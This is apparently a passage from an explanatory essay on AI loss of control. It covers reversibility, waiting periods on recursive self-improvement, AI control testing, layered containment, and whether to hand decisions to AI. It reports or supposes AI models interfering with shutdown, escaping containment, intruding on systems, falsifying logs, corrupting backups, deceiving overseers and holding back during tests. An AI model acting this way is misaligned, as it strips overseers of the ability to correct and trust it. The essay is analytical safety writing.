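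Gruetzemacher proposes making shutdowns less harmful, for example with secure food and medicine supplies and backup power. Officials would be more willing to order a shutdown if they expected manageable side effects. In the example, a fallback that cut the cost of a shutdown from $5 billion to $500 million would bring the threshold back down to 5%. Gruetzemacher argues that governments can begin this work now, without first solving alignment or agreeing to slow AI development. But someone has to pay for spare capacity that is idle in most years, and a company that keeps no fallback can charge less than one that does.

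### Steps that people can reverse only one at a time

Suppose the mail-order company has 12 employees who can process orders without its agent. Each year, one of them leaves and the company doesn't hire a replacement, because the agent does the work more cheaply. Until the last one leaves, the company could reverse that decision by hiring someone, whom the remaining employees would train, but after that nobody is left to do the training.

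A reviewer who judged each decision separately would find it reversible and approve it. POLAR, the gate that scores a sequence by its least reversible step, would at best flag the last decision. By then only one employee could work without the agent, so the company could hardly operate without it. A more useful check would be to switch the agent off for a day each year and see whether orders still go out.

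In a 2025 paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues applied a similar argument to whole societies. Governments and companies have had to consider people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems take over these roles, that need will shrink, and people will lose much of their influence. A company that keeps employees to preserve human influence may lose business to one that doesn't. People could lose influence this way even if no AI system is hostile and each step looks sensible to whoever takes it.

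The argument has some historical support. Several governments that live off oil revenue barely need to tax their citizens and give them little say, although scholars dispute how much oil explains this. But retired people in democracies have a great deal of political power although they no longer work. Votes, property and courts can protect people who aren't economically necessary. It is harder to say whether they would still do so if nearly everyone became economically unnecessary at once, particularly if AI systems also did much of the work of the courts and the police.

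A slow loss of control gives people years to notice and change course, but review and undo don't help much unless someone is responsible for watching the combined effect of all the decisions. Each debt in Australia's Robodebt scheme could be reversed in minutes, yet the government took years to stop the scheme, even with tribunal rulings against it.

### Training a stronger model

Developing a more capable AI model can also be hard to undo. The developer can delete the weights, but not the discoveries that the model has already contributed to its successors. This matters most for recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build the next ones.

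In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), outlined a US law that would include risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

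Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the wait on its own models. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes Amodei explaining that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately improving the next one and gives researchers more time to study it. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also moved the main training of its next models from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more. Amodei calls this "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

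Critics who want a longer slowdown have estimated how much time the wait would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, both used forecasting models from the AI Futures Project, a research group:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
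|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days, or 60 to 90 days for Lifland | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The delays are short because research continues with the best model that has already completed its wait. If a company finishes a slightly better model every month, a 60-day wait means its researchers use the model from two months ago. Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although the true figure may be slightly higher. Lifland's estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and the two analyses aren't independent checks because they rely on the same group's work.

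Lifland supports the waiting period as a first step but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is shorter than that, so Lifland wants to pause AI research and development immediately and then try to negotiate an international agreement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also wants development to stop. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing to 85.

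Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He wants to keep authoritarian states from building AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes people can build it safely. Others doubt that even a modest slowdown is realistic. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that his proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. When Anthropic called for a slowdown earlier in the year, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of one.

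Besides delaying later milestones, the wait could give people time to learn something before they commit themselves. The record so far suggests that 60 days might not be enough for this. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false murder tip in its logs and more than six months to find the January intrusion by Claude Opus 4.6. A 60-day wait would have ended before either discovery, and a 90-day wait before the second. Evaluators who were already looking for problems might find them faster, so the wait should be more useful with the other parts of Amodei's law than alone.

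In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would relax it as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want companies to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. A reviewer who can't understand a system's work won't understand it after a 90-day waiting period either, and a limit on capability addresses that problem. But it requires a reliable measure of how much smarter than people a system is, and somebody with the power to enforce the limit on every developer.

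### When the system interferes

Review and undo depend on accurate records, enough time to act on them, and a system that doesn't interfere. A careless agent can break these conditions by accident, as PocketOS's agent did when it erased the backups. A system working against its overseers has a reason to break all of them. It might falsify its logs, act while nobody is watching, or corrupt the backups people would need to restore the earlier state. In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

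Researchers in AI control test restricted logins, isolated networks and other forms of containment by assuming the system is hostile. In a typical experiment, they instruct one model to do harmful work without a monitor detecting it, then measure how often it succeeds. If the attacking model is weaker than the one the safeguard must eventually contain, or holds back during the test, the safeguard will look stronger than it is.

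Apollo Research starts with what the system is allowed to do, partly because researchers can't yet measure AI capabilities and tendencies well enough to base rules on them. A company would ask whether the setting is high-stakes, whether the system needs each tool, and how narrow its permissions can be while still letting it do the job. The answers are useful even if nobody knows the system's goals. The questions also apply to the incidents of 2026, in which agents repeatedly had access their tasks didn't require.

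Apollo Research expects commercial and strategic pressure to erode these limits. Unless people manage that pressure well, it expects that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which at least one advanced system has, or could acquire, enough abilities, resources and permissions for a single trigger to cause a bounded or strict loss of control. Companies could create this state by giving systems more access, or the systems could expand their own access. Disaster might not follow for years, but the longer the state lasted, the more likely a trigger would be to occur at some point. If a trigger had a 1% chance of occurring each year, the chance of at least one trigger within 50 years would be about 40%.

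An ordinary malfunction could trigger a catastrophe even in a system with good aims, and no complex technology has ever been free of unknown faults. This weakens any plan to replace containment with alignment. Bostrom is right that a more capable system will be better at finding flaws in its restraints, and the July 2026 escape, through previously unknown flaws, is an early example. But a developer who had solved alignment completely would still want limits on what a faulty system could do.

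Suleyman's preference for containment first also has a practical advantage, because a company can quickly check whether a login permits deletion but has no comparable test of whether a model cares about people. His standard for superintelligence is much harder to meet. He wrote that every company, start-up and government would have to keep working on containment and alignment, and he acknowledged that less safe systems might develop faster and operate more freely. If all these organisations have to succeed indefinitely, one careless developer is enough to cause a failure. "Containment first" is therefore more convincing as a reason not to build superintelligence yet than as a plan for living with it. Suleyman partly accepts this, since he proposes specialised systems that he thinks would be easier to contain.

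### Many weak layers

If no single restraint is reliable, a developer can combine several. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) borrows this approach from nuclear power plants, which combine safe design, reaction monitoring, physical barriers and emergency measures outside the plant. The equivalents for AI are a safe design, limits and alarms that respond when a system turns against its owners, isolation from the outside world, and ways to stop a system that has escaped.

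Turchin counts about 30 measures that a developer could use together. Even if each had a 90% chance of failing, the probability that all of them failed would be

0.9^30 ≈ 0.042

or about 4%. So a pile of poor safeguards could make a good one, but only if their failures are unrelated. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the system finds a way around everything at once, for example by deceiving the person who manages all the safeguards. The overall chance of failure is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.042, or about 14%. Another 30 measures would lower it only to about 10%. The results from reviewers are a warning here, because Anthropic's testers and its automated reviewer tended to miss the same commands.

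Repeated use also raises the risk. If 4% were the chance of failure each time a developer ran a dangerous system, the chance of at least one failure would reach 50% after about 17 runs. Turchin therefore recommends using the most powerful systems rarely. With a one-in-10,000 chance of a disastrous error per question, a developer could ask 1,000 questions and have a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. But an AI agent that made a million tool calls at the same error rate would produce about 100 disastrous errors.

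Turchin thinks that layered containment might hold a system of roughly human ability but not a superintelligent one. Its best use would be to stop a human-level system from becoming superintelligent. The layers could also miss slow harm that involves no sudden betrayal. Turchin takes an example from the writer Stanisław Lem, in which an AI system changes the composition of toothpaste to reduce human fertility over the long term, having calculated that this would solve the world's ecological problems.

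### Can safety measures make the eventual failure worse?

Turchin also warns that an elaborate containment system could encourage its owners to run more dangerous experiments. In the philosophy paper *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne turn this worry into an argument against safety measures in general. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so she will die instead of breaking a few bones.

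Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will happen, such as an event that directly kills 10,000 people or more.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. We shouldn't do things that we expect to make matters worse.

It follows that we shouldn't adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle about which premise to reject, though they find the conclusion disturbingly hard to avoid.

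A little algebra shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose a failure without the safety measure would cost L, and a later failure with the measure would cost k times as much. If the measure has a probability q of preventing failure for good, the expected loss with it is (1 − q)·k·L. The measure is worthwhile when this is less than L, which means

q > 1 − 1/k

If the delay doubles the damage, the measure has to succeed more than half the time. If the delay makes the damage ten times worse, it has to succeed more than 90% of the time, and if a hundred times worse, more than 99%. So the argument can hold even if failure is not certain, provided the danger grows quickly enough.

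Cappelen and colleagues consider several replies, including the optimistic one that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. They answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires great precision, which destruction does not. Even if AI improved safety as fast as it increased the danger, a brief lapse could still lead to disaster.

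Another reply is to limit the damage when failures happen, which is the purpose of undo and containment. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures of this kind, such as developing antiviral drugs. But they suggest that a large disaster is far harder to undo than to cause, and argue that such measures may delay failure until AI is more powerful. They make a partial exception for measures that both prevent failures and soften them. A login without deletion rights arguably does both, since it stops many mistakes and limits the damage from the rest.

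The remaining replies are that people might learn from a failure and prevent the next one, that the benefits of AI might outweigh even a catastrophe, and that preventing smaller disasters would save lives in the meantime even if a final one were unavoidable. Cappelen and colleagues respond to the first that their reasoning applies again to each new climb, and to the second that the benefits are speculative. They concede that the third needs case-by-case judgement.

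Cappelen and colleagues' argument assumes that AI capabilities keep growing. If developers stop at a level they can manage, failure is no longer certain, and safety measures that help them get there are a good idea, like chalk that helps a climber reach a safe ledge. The argument also doesn't count against measures that slow the growth itself, such as a waiting period or a ceiling on capabilities. They mention a ban on certain kinds of AI research as one possible consequence of their view.

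How much review and undo reduce risk depends largely on what companies do with the safety they gain. An approval gate makes the mail-order company's agent safer if the agent's access stays the same, but the company may lose that safety if it treats the gate as a reason to let the agent run the warehouse and the bank account. Mark Beall's case for the AI Kill Switch Act comes close to this reasoning, since he argues that companies able to stop their agents can release them faster.

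### Should people hand decisions to superintelligent AI?

So far, people have wanted to avoid losing control, but some have suggested giving it up on purpose. In November 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported an industry debate over whether humans should willingly step aside. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), the report said that some people at Anthropic believed sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over decisions from humans.

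Other AI leaders objected. Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society and Altman against losing "agency and control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. A second report by Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), says he also accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning. Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI* (2026) reports that Suleyman agreed with Amodei's complaint about slogans.

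None of the leaders publicly endorsed handing over government, so their public positions are closer than their argument suggests. It is harder to say where performing tasks ends and governing begins. In the SCHUFA case, the court ruled that producing a credit score counted as a decision if lenders relied on it heavily enough. Similarly, if a parliament always adopted an AI system's draft budget, the system would be setting the budget even though parliament still voted on it.

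The case for handing decisions to AI systems is that they may come to make better judgements than people do. In the off-switch game, a machine that serves people well gets worse results if it defers to an overseer who makes too many mistakes. If an AI system were much better than any minister at preventing famines, a minister's veto could lead to deaths. This argument depends on the system having the right aims and on people being able to confirm that it does. If they can't, they would be handing over decisions on the assumption that its aims are right, and a hostile system has more reason to lie about its aims than about anything else.

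People could reduce the stakes by delegating decisions for a fixed period and keeping the staff and skills to resume making them. They could test the system on famine relief for a year without committing themselves permanently. The arrangement would remain reversible only while people could judge the results for themselves. If their only evidence about the system's performance came from the system, they could renew its mandate every year without ever reviewing its work.
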